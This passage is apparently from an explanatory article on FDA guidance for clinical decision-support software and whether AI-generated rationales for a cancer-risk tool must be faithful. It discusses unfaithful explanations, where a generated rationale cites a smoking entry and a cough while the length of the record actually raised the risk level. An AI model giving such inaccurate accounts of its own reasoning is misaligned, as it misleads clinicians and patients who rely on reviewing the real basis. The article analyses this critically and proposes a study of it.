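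Much of the benefit claimed for unfaithful reasons doesn't depend on presenting them as the cause of the risk level. A system could list the smoking entry and the cough under the heading "Entries to review" and make no claim about what raised the level. Clinicians might still read the list as an explanation if it appears next to a risk level. An experiment could test this by showing one group of clinicians the entries under that heading and another group the same entries under "Why the level rose". It would include some patients whose level is wrong and compare how often each group follows the wrong level.

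### What the FDA expects a clinician to be able to review

Since 2016, US law has excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. To qualify, software must meet four criteria, one of which is that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them when making decisions about a patient.

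Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, list what the agency recommends that developers provide for this criterion:

- the software's purpose and intended users
- the medical information it needs as input
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical validation
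- relevant information about the individual patient, including what is known and unknown

The FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision, because people under time pressure are more likely to accept a computer's suggestion. Faruq and Deoras give the example of a program that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It gives one specific output, which breaks another of the criteria, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. If the same program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would fail the independent review criterion and remain under FDA oversight.

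TrajOnco, which predicts one-year cancer risk, resembles the slower of these two programs. The examples that fail include a system that predicts death in hospital from near-real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care.

A generated rationale alone would probably not be enough to count as the basis that a clinician reviews. It could supply the information about the individual patient on the FDA's list, especially if it included dated entries and listed missing information, such as the imaging reports that TrajOnco never receives. It could not replace the account of the algorithm or the validation results, because a paragraph about one woman's cough does not show how often the system is right. This conclusion is an inference from the list, not an FDA ruling on generated text.

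Whether the rationale must also be faithful depends on what "basis" means. A developer could argue that it means the medical evidence, since the criterion is meant to let clinicians use their own judgement, and an accurate list of entries lets them do that. But the criterion refers to the basis for the software's recommendation. If the length of the record raised the 66-year-old's level, a doctor who confirmed her smoking and cough would have reviewed good reasons for concern, but not what the recommendation was based on.
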